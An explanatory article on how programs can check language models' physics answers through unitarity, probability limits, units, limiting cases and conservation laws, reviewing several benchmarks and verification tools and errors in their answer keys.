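A matrix U is unitary if U†U = 1, where U† is the conjugate transpose of U and 1 is the identity matrix. A program can run this test on formulas or on numbers. For the matrix with rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ), SymPy gets cos²θ + sin²θ on the diagonal of U†U and zero elsewhere, so U†U simplifies to the identity. The program has to declare θ real. Otherwise U† contains the complex conjugate of θ, the sum doesn't simplify, and a correct matrix fails the test.

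When the matrix entries are numerical, the program compares each entry of U†U with the corresponding entry of the identity matrix and allows for rounding. *cirq.is_unitary*, a function in Google Quantum AI's library for programming quantum computers, has a default relative tolerance of 10⁻⁵, so the diagonal entries can be off by about that much. The Hadamard gate, a common operation in quantum computing, has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), both divided by √2. If a model writes 0.707 for 1/√2, the diagonal entries of U†U come out as 0.9997 and the function rejects the matrix, though it accepts the matrix if the model writes 0.70711.

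Approximations need more room than rounding does. When the Hamiltonian H doesn't change with time, the exact evolution is U = e^(−iHt/ħ). For short times a model might use the first-order approximation 1 − iHt/ħ, which gives

U†U = (1 + iHt/ħ)(1 − iHt/ħ) = 1 + (Ht/ħ)².

The first-order terms cancel, but a second-order term remains. If Ht/ħ has size 0.1, the deviation is 0.01 and the total probability is 1.01. The default tolerance would reject this answer even if the question asked for a first-order result, so the tolerance has to be slightly above 0.01. The same approximation is not good enough for a long simulation, because after 100 such steps the total would be 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7.

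A loose tolerance lets real errors through, so the program can also halve t and repeat the test. For the first-order approximation, the deviation falls to a quarter, from 0.01 to 0.0025. If the model had dropped the i and written 1 − Ht/ħ, the total probability would be 0.81 at the original time and 0.9025 at half that time. The deviation would fall only by about half, which would show that the formula is already wrong at first order.

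Many wrong matrices are unitary. If a model drops the minus sign in e^(−iHt/ħ), the result describes evolution backward in time but still passes the unitarity test. Rithvik (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Quantum Mechanics*, gave 15 models a multiple-choice question about which unitary matrix satisfies U†σ_zU = σ_x, where σ_x and σ_z represent a particle's spin along two axes. All four options are unitary, and one of the wrong ones produces σ_y instead of σ_x, so the program has to test the equation itself.

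### Reflection and transmission at a step

Suppose a beam of particles with energy E reaches a point where the potential energy jumps from 0 to V. If E is greater than V, classical particles slow down and continue. In quantum mechanics, some of them bounce back. MIT's *8.04 Quantum Physics Lecture XV* derives the amplitudes of the reflected and transmitted waves by requiring the wavefunction and its slope to be continuous at the step:

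r = (k₁ − k₂)/(k₁ + k₂) and t = 2k₁/(k₁ + k₂).

Here k₁ and k₂ are proportional to the particles' speeds before and after the step. If E = 2V, the kinetic energy halves at the step, so k₂ = k₁/√2. This gives r = 0.172 and t = 1.172. The reflection probability is R = |r|² = 0.029, while |t|² is 1.373. If a model reports |t|² as the transmission probability, the two probabilities add up to 1.402 instead of 1, and the answer fails the check.

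The mistake is using |t|² as the share of particles that cross the step. |t|² compares particle densities, and slower particles are closer together. The share that crosses depends on the flow, which is density times speed. Multiplying |t|² by the velocity factor k₂/k₁ gives a transmission of 1.373 × 0.707 = 0.971, so transmission and reflection add up to 1. LibreTexts' *Potential step* includes this factor by defining both shares as ratios of currents.

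The person who writes the checker can forget the same factor. Given the correct amplitudes 0.172 and 1.172, a checker that adds their squares gets 1.402 and rejects a correct answer. The mistake is easy to make because adding the squares works for a barrier with the same potential on both sides, where the particles return to their original speed. The checker must also account for whether the model reported an amplitude or a share. If it applied the factor to a share of 0.971, which already includes it, the total would be 0.716 and the checker would again reject a correct answer.

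When E is below the step's height V, k₂ is imaginary, and the factor must be the real part of k₂/k₁, which is zero. If E = V/2, for example, the step reflects every particle. The wave still extends a short distance past the step, and |t|² is 2, but no current flows there, so the transmission is zero. If the program used the magnitude of k₂/k₁, which is 1 in this example, reflection and transmission would add up to 3.

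Checking the total can also expose an error when both shares look reasonable. If the potential drops at the step and the particles' speed doubles, R is 0.111 and |t|² is 0.444. Both could be probabilities, but they add up to 0.556. Multiplying |t|² by the speed ratio of 2 gives a transmission of 0.889 and a total of 1.

However, a model that treats the original step classically would report no reflection and full transmission. Those shares add up to 1, so the check would miss the error. It would also miss an answer that swapped 0.029 and 0.971.

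### A bound that can mark the edge of a theory

For scattering in three dimensions, physicists split the wave into *partial waves*, each with its own angular momentum l. The number S_l is a partial wave's outgoing amplitude divided by its incoming amplitude. The outgoing wave cannot carry more probability than the incoming wave, so |S_l| ≤ 1. Particle physicists often work with a_l = (S_l − 1)/(2i) instead, and the bound then implies |a_l| ≤ 1.

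Quigg and Shrock (2009), in *Gedanken Worlds without Higgs*, apply this to Enrico Fermi's early theory of the weak force, in which four particles interact at a single point. For a muon neutrino and an electron that turn into a muon and an electron neutrino, the theory gives

a₀ = G_F E²/(π√2),

where E is the total collision energy and G_F is a measured constant, about 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ per GeV². At 100 GeV this is 0.026, but at 1,000 GeV it is 2.6. The bound fails above about 620 GeV. Quigg and Shrock read this as a sign that the theory must change below that energy, and it does. The W boson, with a mass of 80.4 GeV, carries the force between the particles, so they don't really interact at a point.

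Fermi's theory is an *effective theory*, one that describes nature only up to a certain energy. If a question asks for the theory's prediction of a₀ at 1,000 GeV, 2.6 is correct, and rejecting it is a false alarm. If the question asks what an experiment would measure, 2.6 is wrong even if the algebra is correct. A checker should therefore report "outside the theory's range" separately from "wrong".

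The calculation is usually an approximation too. A lowest-order amplitude a_l is normally a real number, so S_l = 1 + 2ia_l gives |S_l|² = 1 + 4a_l². This is above 1 at every energy, for the same reason that 1 − iHt/ħ fails the matrix test. Physicists therefore apply looser bounds to a_l, and Quigg and Shrock use the least restrictive. A common stricter bound, |Re a_l| ≤ ½, would lower the limit for Fermi's theory from 620 to about 440 GeV, so a checker needs to record which bound it used.

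According to *What is the scale of new physics behind the muon g−2?* (2021), when a lowest-order amplitude reaches the stricter bound, higher-order terms must change it by at least 40% to restore unitarity. The paper recommends treating a violation as the point where the approximation stops being reliable. *Which EFT* (2019) likewise says that unitarity itself is never in doubt.

Physicists have disagreed about whether a violation also shows the energy at which new particles should appear, and a checker can't settle this from a single amplitude. Aydemir, Anber and Donoghue (2012), in *Self-healing of unitarity in effective field theories*, found theories in which the energy of the violation is unrelated to the energy of new physics, and higher-order terms restore unitarity without any new physics. *Self-healing unitarity is an optical illusion* (2023) agrees that these terms can repair the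 violation, but finds that the conditions for the repair themselves limit the theory's energy range.

Passing the test also does not show that an effective theory is sound. *Unitarity Bounds on Effective Field Theories at the LHC* (2021) calls passing necessary but not sufficient. At a proton collider, a theory can pass partly because few of the protons' constituents carry enough energy to reach the range where the theory fails.

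### Probabilities that quantum mechanics rules out

A probability between 0 and 1 can still be physically impossible. The standard example is the CHSH game. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2010) describes it in detail. A referee sends Alice and Bob one random bit each, and each replies with a bit without communicating with the other. They win if their replies match, unless both received a 1, in which case the replies must differ.

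If both always reply 0, they win in three of the four cases, or 75% of the time. No fixed plan does better, because replies that match in the first three cases also match in the fourth. Shared random numbers don't help, since they only mix fixed plans.

A pair of entangled particles does help. Alice measures hers at an angle of 0 or π/4, depending on her bit, and Bob measures his at π/8 or −π/8. The probability that their replies match is the squared cosine of the difference between the angles. In three of the four cases the difference is π/8, and the replies match with probability cos²(π/8), or about 0.854. When both bits are 1, the difference is 3π/8, and the replies differ with the same probability. Tsirelson's inequality shows that no quantum strategy can do better.

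In a question about this game, Rithvik lists 0.875 as a wrong option. A test that only requires a number between 0 and 1 would accept it, and so would a rule against faster-than-light communication. *Nonlocal Games Through Communication Complexity and Quantum Cryptography* (2025) describes a hypothetical device, the PR box, that wins every round without letting Alice send Bob a message. The limit of 0.854 comes specifically from quantum mechanics, so a programmer has to add it as a separate rule.

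That rule applies directly only to the probability of winning a single game. The limit for winning both of two independent games is 0.854², or 0.729, as *Non-local games and communication complexity with noisy entanglement* (2026) confirms, so an answer of 0.8 is impossible even though it is below 0.854. The rule also doesn't apply directly to experimental counts. In 100 rounds with the best strategy, the expected number of wins is about 85 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so 88 wins would be unremarkable.

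### When the total may fall below 1

The requirement U†U = 1 applies only to closed systems. For a decaying particle with the complex energy E − iΓ/2, the probability that it still exists after time t is e^(−Γt/ħ). When Γt/ħ is 0.5, this is 0.607, and the other 0.393 is the probability that it has decayed. A checker for such problems should require only that the total survival probability never rises. This still catches a sign error in the imaginary part, which would give a probability of 1.649.

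Absorption has a similar effect in scattering. If |S_l| is 0.6, then 36% of the partial wave comes back out in its original form and 64% goes into other reactions. A checker that required |S_l| = 1 would reject this correct result.

In other open systems, the total probability stays at 1 but the evolution still isn't unitary. One of Rithvik's questions involves an excited atom that emits light and settles into its ground state. An atom that starts in the ground state stays there, so two different starting states end up the same. No unitary operator can do that, because its inverse would have to turn that one final state back into both starting states. The right rules to use here are those for density matrices, which still apply.

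But invoking a non-Hermitian theory doesn't remove every limit. Quasi-Hermitian quantum theory changes how probabilities are calculated so that certain non-Hermitian operators can represent measurable quantities. *Locality and Exceptional Points in Pseudo-Hermitian Physics* (2023) proves that this theory can't beat the ordinary quantum limit in games like CHSH, so 0.875 remains impossible.

### A benchmark that checks only the letter

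Rithvik's benchmark has 20 multiple-choice questions on quantum mechanics. Fifteen models, mostly from 2025 or earlier and ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, answered each question three times. They scored about 92% on derivations and 42% on numerical problems. When they could run Python, the numerical score rose only to 47%, and the score for the decaying atom fell from 82% to 67%. Rithvik attributes that fall to errors in the models' code.

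The paper's "automatic verification" is a program that grades each answer by extracting the chosen letter and comparing it with an answer key. The program doesn't check the algebra or the physics, so the scores depend on the key being right.

One question is about the energy levels of H = p²/2m + iV₀x. This Hamiltonian isn't Hermitian, but it stays the same when both space and time are reversed, a property called *PT symmetry*. Some Hamiltonians with PT symmetry have only real energy levels. According to the answer key, this one has complex energy levels because its states break the symmetry.

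In suitable units, H is the *complex Airy operator*, −d²/dx² + ix. Grebenkov, Helffer and Henry (2016), in *The complex Airy operator with a semi-permeable barrier*, explain that on the whole line it has no eigenvalues, real or complex. If ψ(x) were a solution with eigenvalue λ, then shifting it right by any real distance a would give a solution ψ(x − a) with eigenvalue λ + ia, so the eigenvalues would fill a continuous line. But other properties of the operator allow only isolated eigenvalues, so it has none. This answer is not among the question's four options.

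The answer changes if the particle can't move along the whole line. Grebenkov and colleagues note that there are infinitely many eigenvalues when the particle is to the right of a wall at x = 0. The lowest is about 1.17 + 2.02i. For a particle between two walls, *The Complex Airy Operator as Explicitly Solvable PT-symmetrical Model* (2021) finds that every eigenvalue is real if the imaginary potential is weak enough. As the potential gets stronger, pairs of eigenvalues meet and become complex.

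A numerical check could therefore seem to confirm the key. The ends of a computer's grid act as walls, so the program would find complex eigenvalues on a long grid. Moving the walls would reveal the error, but making the grid finer wouldn't. With a single wall at x = −10, the lowest eigenvalue is about 1.17 − 7.98i. With the wall at −11, it is 1.17 − 8.98i. It keeps changing as the wall moves because the wall produces it, and it isn't an eigenvalue of the original problem.

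Rithvik reports an average score of 95.6% for this question number but labels the question "Weak Measurement" in the results, so it is unclear whether nearly all the models chose the faulty answer or the score belongs to a different question.

Direct calculation from the printed problems contradicts at least three other keys.

| Quantity in the question | Key | Calculated value |
|---|---|---|
| Entanglement of two interacting spins, from 0 to 1 | 0.71 | 0.866 |
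| Largest difference between two states' probabilities of giving a chosen measurement result | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| Probability that a displaced oscillator is above its ground state | 0.71 | 0.865 |

In the first problem, the state combines two parts with the same energy. Their relative phase stays constant, so the entanglement keeps its initial value of 0.866. Rithvik gives this value in the explanation, then claims that it changes to 0.750. In the second problem, a measurement at an angle of −π/8 gives the chosen result with probability 0.854 for one state and 0.146 for the other. The difference is 0.707, so 0.5 can't be the maximum. The calculated value isn't among the options for any of these three questions.

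All three keys are between 0 and 1, so they would pass a range test. Checking the total probability would at least cast doubt on the third, because Rithvik's explanation puts about 25% of the probability in the ground state and about 73% above it, which leaves 2% unaccounted for.

Two of these three questions are among the five numerical ones, so the 42% average is a poor measure of how well the models calculate. The 92% for derivations is more reliable because the answer keys for all five derivations are correct.

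A wrong answer key might also explain why the most capable group of models scored 6.7% on the oscillator problem while the cheapest group scored 26.7%. A model that correctly calculated 0.865 would probably choose the nearest option, 0.83, and lose the point. Rithvik instead suggests overfitting in the stronger models' training. Access to Python raised the average score on the problem from 24% to 53%, which complicates the wrong-key explanation. Better calculation should not bring models closer to a wrong key, unless the prompts defined the oscillator's starting state differently from the paper.

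## Checking units, limiting cases and conservation laws

Limits on probability help only with answers that involve probabilities, but nearly every physics answer has units. Many problems also have a special case with a known result or a quantity that must stay constant. A program can check all three without knowing the correct answer.

### Units as lists of exponents

A program can store a quantity's dimensions as a list of exponents of mass, length and time. Speed is length divided by time, so its list is (0, 1, −1), and the list for energy is (1, 2, −2). Quantities involving temperature or electric current need more entries. Multiplying two quantities adds their lists. The program allows addition, subtraction and equality only between quantities with matching lists. The input of a sine, logarithm or exponential must be dimensionless, with a list of all zeros.

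The height of the ball in the first section is h₀ + v₀t − gt²/2. The lists of v₀ and t, (0, 1, −1) and (0, 0, 1), add up to (0, 1, 0), which is a length. The acceleration g has the list (0, 1, −2), so gt² is also a length. If a model omits the square, the program rejects the formula because gt is a speed and can't be subtracted from a length. This check no longer works once the model substitutes numbers, because nothing in 20 + 15t − 5t² shows that the 5 comes from an acceleration. The Python library Pint avoids this problem by keeping a unit attached to each number.

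The program also needs the right list for each symbol, and one letter can have several meanings. In fluid dynamics, ν is usually the kinematic viscosity, with the list (0, 2, −1). For a fluid moving at speed U through a pipe of diameter D, UD/ν is a pure number, the Reynolds number. A program that treats ν as a frequency gets an area and may reject a correct formula. In *AI Buckingham*, Cheng, Zhang and He (2026) have a language model propose the list for each quantity, then compare it with definitions retrieved from a collection of 247 physical quantities. The search leaves out the proposed exponents so that a wrong guess can't bias it toward a matching definition. The model must revise any list that conflicts with the definition.

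Some formulas contain constants with unstated units. Suppose a model writes a drag force as av + bv², where v is speed, and later gives a/b as a time. Each line looks acceptable alone because a and b could have any units. But both terms in the first line must be forces, so a is a mass per time, b is a mass per length, and a/b is a speed. A program can find such conflicts by treating the exponents in the unstated units as unknowns in a set of linear equations. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) describes software that uses this method when searching for formulas to fit data. The software checks individual operations first, then solves all the equations together, which rules out some candidates that passed the individual checks.

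A units check can't detect a wrong factor that has no units. For a pendulum making small swings, the only combination of its length L and g that gives a time is √(L/g), so units determine the period except for a constant, which is 2π. Leaving out the 2π changes the calculated period of a 1 m pendulum from 2.0 s to 0.32 s, but both answers have the correct units. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (2026) includes 26 tasks in which units determine everything but a constant. A units check also can't distinguish quantities with the same dimensions, such as an initial and a final speed, or a torque and an energy.

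Particle physicists often choose units in which ħ = c = 1, and this makes the check much weaker. Setting c to 1 gives lengths and times the same units, and setting ħ to 1 makes those units the inverse of a mass. The three exponents M, L and T then collapse into one, M − L − T, which is 1 for a mass, an energy or a momentum, and 0 for a speed. A formula that adds a momentum to an energy now passes, and so does an answer that gives mv as the kinetic energy. Putting ħ and c back doesn't help, because some combination of their powers can always repair the units, for example by turning the wrong answer mv into mvc.

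Checking the remaining exponent still catches some errors. In Fermi's theory of the weak force, from the previous section, the amplitude is G_F E²/(π√2). G_F has exponent −2 and E² has exponent 2, so the amplitude is a pure number, as it should be. If a model wrote E in place of E², the total would be −1 and the check would fail. To run the full test, a program should require the model to keep ħ and c in its derivation.

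### A formula with the right units and the right limit

In special relativity, a particle of mass m and speed v has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Suppose a model instead multiplies the Newtonian formula mv²/2 by γ, perhaps because the relativistic momentum is γmv. The result, γmv²/2, has the units of energy and correctly reduces to mv²/2 at low speeds, where γ approaches 1. But at v = 0.8c, where γ is 5/3, it gives 0.533mc², which is 20% below the correct 0.667mc².

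Testing the opposite limit exposes the error. As v approaches c, the kinetic energy K should approach pc, where p is the momentum, because the particle's mass matters less and less. The false formula approaches only half of pc. The program has to compare K with pc explicitly, because both formulas would pass a test that only checked whether the energy grows without limit near c.

Checking two limits may not be enough. The formula p²c²/(pc + 2mc²) has the right units and is correct in both limits, but at 0.8c it also gives the wrong kinetic energy, 0.533mc². A stronger test is to check that dK/dp equals v at every speed, because a force that increases the momentum by a small amount dp does work v dp.

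| Test | Required result | (γ − 1)mc² | γmv²/2 | p²c²/(pc + 2mc²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | energy | energy | energy | energy |
| K divided by mv²/2, as v approaches 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| K divided by pc, as v approaches c | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| dK/dp at v = 0.8c | 0.8c | 0.8c | 0.544c | 0.64c |

The last test requires the correct formula for momentum but not for energy. If the programmer entered p = mv, (γ − 1)mc² would fail the test and mv²/2 would pass.

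Rounding can also reverse the result of a numerical limit test. At 0.3 m/s, v/c is one billionth, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds γ to exactly 1. The correct formula then gives zero energy and fails the test, while the false one gives mv²/2 and passes. Expanding the formula symbolically for small v avoids this. So does testing at higher speeds, such as 0.1c and 0.01c, and checking that the difference from mv²/2 shrinks as expected.

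Limit tests, too, are valid only for some problems. Quantum results often approach classical ones as ħ goes to zero, but a checker that required this of every answer would reject some correct ones. At the potential step in the previous section, 2.9% of the particles are reflected, although classical particles would all continue. That share depends only on the ratio of the speeds before and after the step, so it stays at 2.9% however small ħ is. The reflection persists because the step is perfectly abrupt. If the potential changes gradually, the reflection vanishes as ħ goes to zero and the test works.

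### Quantities that must stay constant

Energy conservation also shows that γmv²/2 is the wrong formula for kinetic energy. Suppose a particle of mass 10m, initially at rest, breaks into two particles of mass 3m that fly apart at 0.8c. The initial energy is 10mc². The masses of the two particles account for 6mc², so their kinetic energies must add up to 4mc². The correct formula gives 2mc² for each particle. The false one gives 1.6mc² for each, so the total is 0.8mc² too low.

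When an answer describes motion over time, a program can differentiate the conserved quantity and test whether the result is zero. *ASTRA* (White, 2026) describes software for analyzing astronomical data that includes such conservation checks. For the ball, the energy per kilogram is v²/2 + 10h, where h is the height and v the velocity. With the correct velocity, 15 − 10t, the derivative of the energy is zero at all times. If a model gives the correct height but writes the velocity as 15 − 5t, the derivative is 75 − 75t. This is zero only at t = 1 s, so a numerical test only at that moment would miss the error.

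The total energy can be constant but wrong. If the model misreads the problem and starts the ball from the ground, the total is 112.5 joules per kilogram and its derivative is zero throughout the flight. The correct total, calculated from the numbers in the question, is 312.5 joules per kilogram, so the program should also compare the model's total with this value.

The program also has to identify which quantities are conserved in the problem. Suppose a 2 kg cart moving at 3 m/s hits a 1 kg cart at rest and sticks to it. If no outside force acts along the track, momentum is conserved and the carts move off together at 2 m/s. Their kinetic energy falls from 9 J to 6 J, mostly because the impact deforms and heats them. A program that required kinetic energy to stay constant would reject this correct answer and accept 2.45 m/s, even though that speed would raise the momentum from 6 to 7.35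 kg·m/s.

A symmetry test can catch the same wrong answer by changing the problem in a way that has a known effect on the answer. If both carts start 5 m/s faster, their final velocity must also be 5 m/s higher, because this is the same collision seen from a moving train. The momentum formula's answer rises from 2 to 7 m/s, as it should, but the answer from the formula that conserves kinetic energy rises from 2.45 to only 7.14 m/s. Swapping the labels of the carts would not catch the error, since both formulas treat the two carts alike.

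The train test applies only at speeds far below that of light. Other symmetry tests can reject correct answers, because a symmetric problem may have an asymmetric answer. A marble released near the top of a ridge between two identical valleys comes to rest in one of them, so a program shouldn't require the marble's final position to be symmetric.

### Limits on sign and size

Range checks are the simplest to write, but each has a scope that a programmer can easily forget.

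| Rule | Where it applies | Correct result outside its scope |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency is at most 1 − T_c/T_h | Engines that run in a cycle between a hot source at T_h and a cold one at T_c | A heat pump between 300 K and 500 K can deliver up to 2.5 J of heat per joule of work |
| Speed is at most c | Matter and signals | A laser turning at one radian per second sweeps a spot across the Moon at 384,000 km/s |
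| Mass is positive | Ordinary objects | A plate with a hole can be modeled as a full plate plus a disc of negative mass |
| Absolute temperature is positive | Systems with no upper limit on their energy | A group of two-level atoms with most atoms in the upper level has a negative temperature |

The first rule, known as the Carnot limit, also depends on the temperature scale. For an engine between 500 K and 300 K, the limit is 40%. These temperatures are 227 and 27 in degrees Celsius, and a program that used those numbers would calculate a limit of 88% and accept an impossible engine with an efficiency of 60%.

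### What existing systems test

*CMPhysBench* (2025), a benchmark in condensed matter physics, recommends building checks of units, conservation laws and limiting cases into the way models generate answers. Several systems from 2026 automate some of these checks. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues) checks each step while a model is solving a problem, and *Infinite Problem Generator* (Sharan, Hebbale and Kumar) filters computer-generated physics problems. *SciIF* (Su, Wu and colleagues) grades finished answers, and White's ASTRA checks conclusions drawn from astronomical data.

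| Source | What the system tests | What its authors say a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Zi and colleagues | Format, arithmetic and units of each step | The step is valid as a calculation, but not necessarily as science |
| Sharan and colleagues | Whether the solution code runs and gives a finite result of reasonable sign and size | The problem has a consistent numerical solution, which may still be implausible |
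| Su and colleagues | Whether the answer states the required units, assumptions and checks | A reader can audit the answer; its correctness gets a separate score |
| White | Units, agreement with published relations, and sometimes a benchmark derived from basic equations | The program carried out the procedure, but the conclusion may still be wrong |

A *process reward model* scores individual steps of a solution instead of only the final answer. Zi and colleagues run a conventional program before their reward model. The program repeats each calculation, requires agreement to about one part in 100,000, and uses Pint to compare the units. The reward model then scores the steps that pass. They write that the program "does not strictly guarantee scientific correctness". In their example, a model is asked for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 3 m/s, which is 9 J, but calculates the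 momentum, 6 kg·m/s. The step passes because its arithmetic and units are right for a momentum.

Comparing the final units with those the question requires would catch this error, because kg·m/s is not a unit of energy. But it wouldn't catch an answer that used the initial speed instead of the final one. Zi and colleagues therefore trained the reward model on 140,000 correct steps and 140,000 wrong ones that pass the program's checks. To create each wrong step, GPT-5.2 proposed a wrong formula or a swapped variable, and a solver recalculated the result so that the arithmetic was right.

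Adding the program raised the average score on ProcessBench, which tests whether a system can find errors in solutions to mathematics problems, from 68.8 to 74.2 out of 100. Few quantities in these problems have units, so most of the gain probably came from checking the arithmetic. The average improvement on science problems was 3.6%. Zi and colleagues take this as evidence that models' failures in physical reasoning come largely from structural and unit errors. But they tested only with the whole program on or off, so the result doesn't show how much the units check contributed. The check also depends on a small language model to extract the given quantities from the question, and this model captured them all correctly in 95.2% of validation cases.

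Sharan and colleagues used their system to turn 165 textbook mechanics problems into 1,335 new ones. A language model gives each variable a permitted range, and the system accepts a problem only if its solution code gives a finite result that passes basic checks, such as time being positive. They acknowledge that a car accelerating at 20g could still pass these checks. One reason is that values can be reasonable separately but not together. A force of 200,000 N is plausible for a locomotive and a mass of 1,000 kg for a small car, but together they give an acceleration of about 20g, which would take the car to 100 km/h in 0.14 seconds.

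Their rules can also cause false alarms. They list a friction coefficient above 1 as physically impossible, though racing tires on dry asphalt can exceed 1. Another filter flags any result above 10¹⁵ or below 10⁻¹⁵ as possibly unrealistic, which would include the mass of the Earth in kilograms. Their reported 99.85% success rate for verification matches the share of problems whose code gave a finite number, so it isn't evidence that the values were plausible. They don't measure how many bad problems the range checks removed. They suggest adding a formal constraint solver in future work to enforce conservation laws more strictly.

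SciIF contains 334 university-level problems in physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. Each comes with requirements such as stating the units or checking a boundary condition. SciIF uses fixed rules for grading where possible, including checking units and substituting boundary or limiting values. When a rule can't give a reliable result, two model judges, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, must both approve the answer. The judges aren't allowed to fill in a check that the tested model left out.

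The strongest models got more than 80% of the answers right, but on problems with several requirements, none met all of them more than 29.6% of the time. A correct answer fails if it omits a required statement about units, so a failed answer isn't necessarily physically impossible. GPT-5.2 met the units requirement only 38.3% of the time. The result also depends on how clearly the instructions define a pass. In one calibration, the two judges' scores were 68.7% and 88.0% before Su and colleagues clarified the criteria, and 79.1% and 81.4% afterward.

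Su and colleagues also used the requirements to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Training on example solutions raised its correctness from 24.3% to 30.2%. Further training that rewarded explicit evidence raised correctness only to 31.7%, about five more problems, but raised the share of answers meeting all requirements from 3.1% to 7.0%. The reward had more effect on what the model wrote down than on whether its answers were right. The study doesn't separate the effect of the fixed rules from that of the judges.

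White distinguishes three levels of physical validation and calls the first, checking units, "necessary but weak". The second compares a result with published relations, which helps only if they apply to the data. The third derives the benchmark from basic equations. White tested this third level on 24 filaments, long threads of gas in space that can collapse under their own gravity. Whether a filament collapses depends on σ/√(GM/L), where σ measures the spread of the gas's speeds, G is the gravitational constant, and M/L is the mass per unit length. This ratio is 1/√2, or about 0.707, at the threshold for collapse.

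ASTRA's stored knowledge contained √2 instead, and an earlier version of the paper had the same error. Both values are pure numbers, so a units check can't tell them apart. When the measured ratio of about 1.01 is compared with √2, the filaments appear to have about twice the mass that the gas's motion can support, but with the correct value they have only about half. ASTRA found the error by numerically solving the equations for a cylinder of gas in balance.

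White also gave the task to Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, with tools for running code, and added a note containing the wrong value, √2, in half of the 12 runs. All six runs with the note adopted that value, but it made the main mass ratio wrong and reversed the conclusion in only one. Without the note, two of six runs used the correct value, and none derived it. The test covered one task and models from one company, and White does not claim that such models couldn't do the derivation if properly instructed. The reports from all six runs with the note also included the correct formula for the critical mass per unit length, M/L = 2σ²/G. Substituting it into σ/√(GM/L) gives 1/√2, so one line of algebra would have exposed the contradiction.

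## Checking research results when no reference answer exists

Problems at the research frontier have no reference answer because nobody has solved them yet, so physicists rely on consistency checks, such as those on units and limiting cases.

Software that runs a set of such checks can issue a *certificate*, like the ones for energy levels, which records that none of the tests found an inconsistency. A certificate doesn't prove that the answer is correct, and its strength depends entirely on which tests the software runs.

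### Two theories for the same physics

Yu built DualityCert to issue certificates for *dualities*, which are claims that two theories with different particles and forces describe the same physics. Nathan Seiberg proposed a family of them in the 1990s for theories with supersymmetry, which gives every particle a partner. The two theories in a Seiberg pair differ at high energies but become indistinguishable at low energies. According to Yu, the original evidence for this equivalence consisted of consistency checks, and no proof assistant yet covers it.

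Physicists label a force by its symmetry group, which is SU(3) for the strong nuclear force. In Seiberg's original example, a theory with an SU(N) force and F kinds, or *flavors*, of matter pairs with a theory that has an SU(F − N) force and the same number of flavors. The second theory also has F² extra fields called mesons, which its force doesn't act on. For instance, an SU(3) theory with 5 flavors pairs with an SU(2) theory that has 5 flavors and 25 mesons.

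DualityCert works with *quiver* theories, which physicists draw as networks. Each node represents a force, and each arrow represents a matter field acted on by the forces at both ends. A claim consists of two such networks, with a charge for every field and a list of the interactions.

### The four families of tests

The sharpest tests use *anomalies*, numbers that physicists calculate from the charges of a theory's particles. Anomalies of the kind that DualityCert compares have the same value at high and low energies. If two theories agree at low energies, these numbers must therefore match, even when the particles are completely different. One of them comes from the *R-charge*, a charge that every field in these theories carries:

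Tr R³ = Σ (N² − 1) + Σ d(R − 1)³.

The first sum runs over the forces. An SU(N) force has N² − 1 carriers, and the supersymmetric partner of each has R-charge 1. The second runs over the matter fields, each with d components and R-charge R. The matter fields have R-charge 0.4 in the SU(3) theory and 0.6 in the SU(2) theory, and the mesons have 0.8.

| Contribution to Tr R³ | SU(3) theory | SU(2) theory |
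|---|---|---|
| Partners of the force carriers | 8 | 3 |
| Matter that feels the force | 30 × (−0.6)³ = −6.48 | 20 × (−0.4)³ = −1.28 |
| Mesons | none | 25 × (−0.2)³ = −0.20 |
| Total | 1.52 | 1.52 |

If a model left out the mesons, the SU(2) total would be 1.72 and the claim would fail. DualityCert calculates with exact fractions, so it needs no tolerance for rounding. It also compares Tr R, which is −10 in both theories. Finally, it checks that certain other anomalies cancel within each theory, because a theory is inconsistent if they don't.

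Other tests check the *superpotential*, the expression that lists the interactions. The R-charges in each term must add up to exactly 2. In the SU(2) theory, one term combines two matter fields with a meson, with charges 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2. Lowering the meson's charge by 1/3, one of the errors in Yu's benchmark, would reduce the total to about 1.67.

DualityCert also compares the *central charge* a, which roughly measures how many independent ways a theory has to vary. It equals 3(3 Tr R³ − Tr R)/32, which is 1.365 for both theories in the example. The formula uses only the two traces, so if both traces already match, this test can't fail and adds no independent evidence.

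The remaining family of checks compares the *chiral ring*, a set of field combinations that dual theories should share. DualityCert lists combinations up to a limited length, removes those that the interactions make equivalent, and compares the counts. Yu calls this a proxy because it leaves out several kinds of combination and all quantum corrections. Corresponding combinations can also differ in length in a true duality, since a single meson in one theory can correspond to a pair of fields in the other. When a theory contains fields like the mesons, the software therefore sorts combinations by R-charge instead of length.

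The chiral-ring comparison is a limited proxy, but it is the only one of the four families of checks that can detect a missing interaction or an interaction with the wrong sign. Neither error changes the charges or the number of fields, so the anomalies and the central charge stay the same, and the remaining terms still have R-charge 2.

### What the certificate leaves open

DualityCert lists 23 tests. For a typical valid pair in the benchmark, 11 pass and the software doesn't judge the other 12. It marks six of these "unknown" because the claim lacks the necessary data, four "not applicable" because they are switched off by default, and two "not implemented". A claim receives a certificate if at least one test passes and none fails. In principle, one pass and 22 unjudged tests would be enough, so the certificate records every test's status.

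Yu notes that DualityCert checks the R-charges in a claim for consistency but does not derive them. It skips the further calculation needed to find the charges that hold at low energies, so the central charges it compares are provisional.

It also doesn't test for the *Witten anomaly*, which makes an SU(2) theory inconsistent if it has an odd number of doublets, the basic type of matter field. For SU(2), the software instead requires the arrows pointing into a node to balance those pointing out. A balanced count is always even, so this convention should exclude most cases of the Witten anomaly. But it would also reject a node with three doublets on one side and one on the other, even though the total is even.

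### Repairing 145 broken claims

Yu used DualityCert to test whether language models can repair a false duality. The benchmark starts from valid pairs of theories and introduces one error into the second theory of each. In 52 claims a field has the wrong R-charge, in 42 a force has the wrong size, in 38 an interaction is missing, and in 13 an interaction has the wrong sign. The model receives both theories and must return a corrected version of the second.

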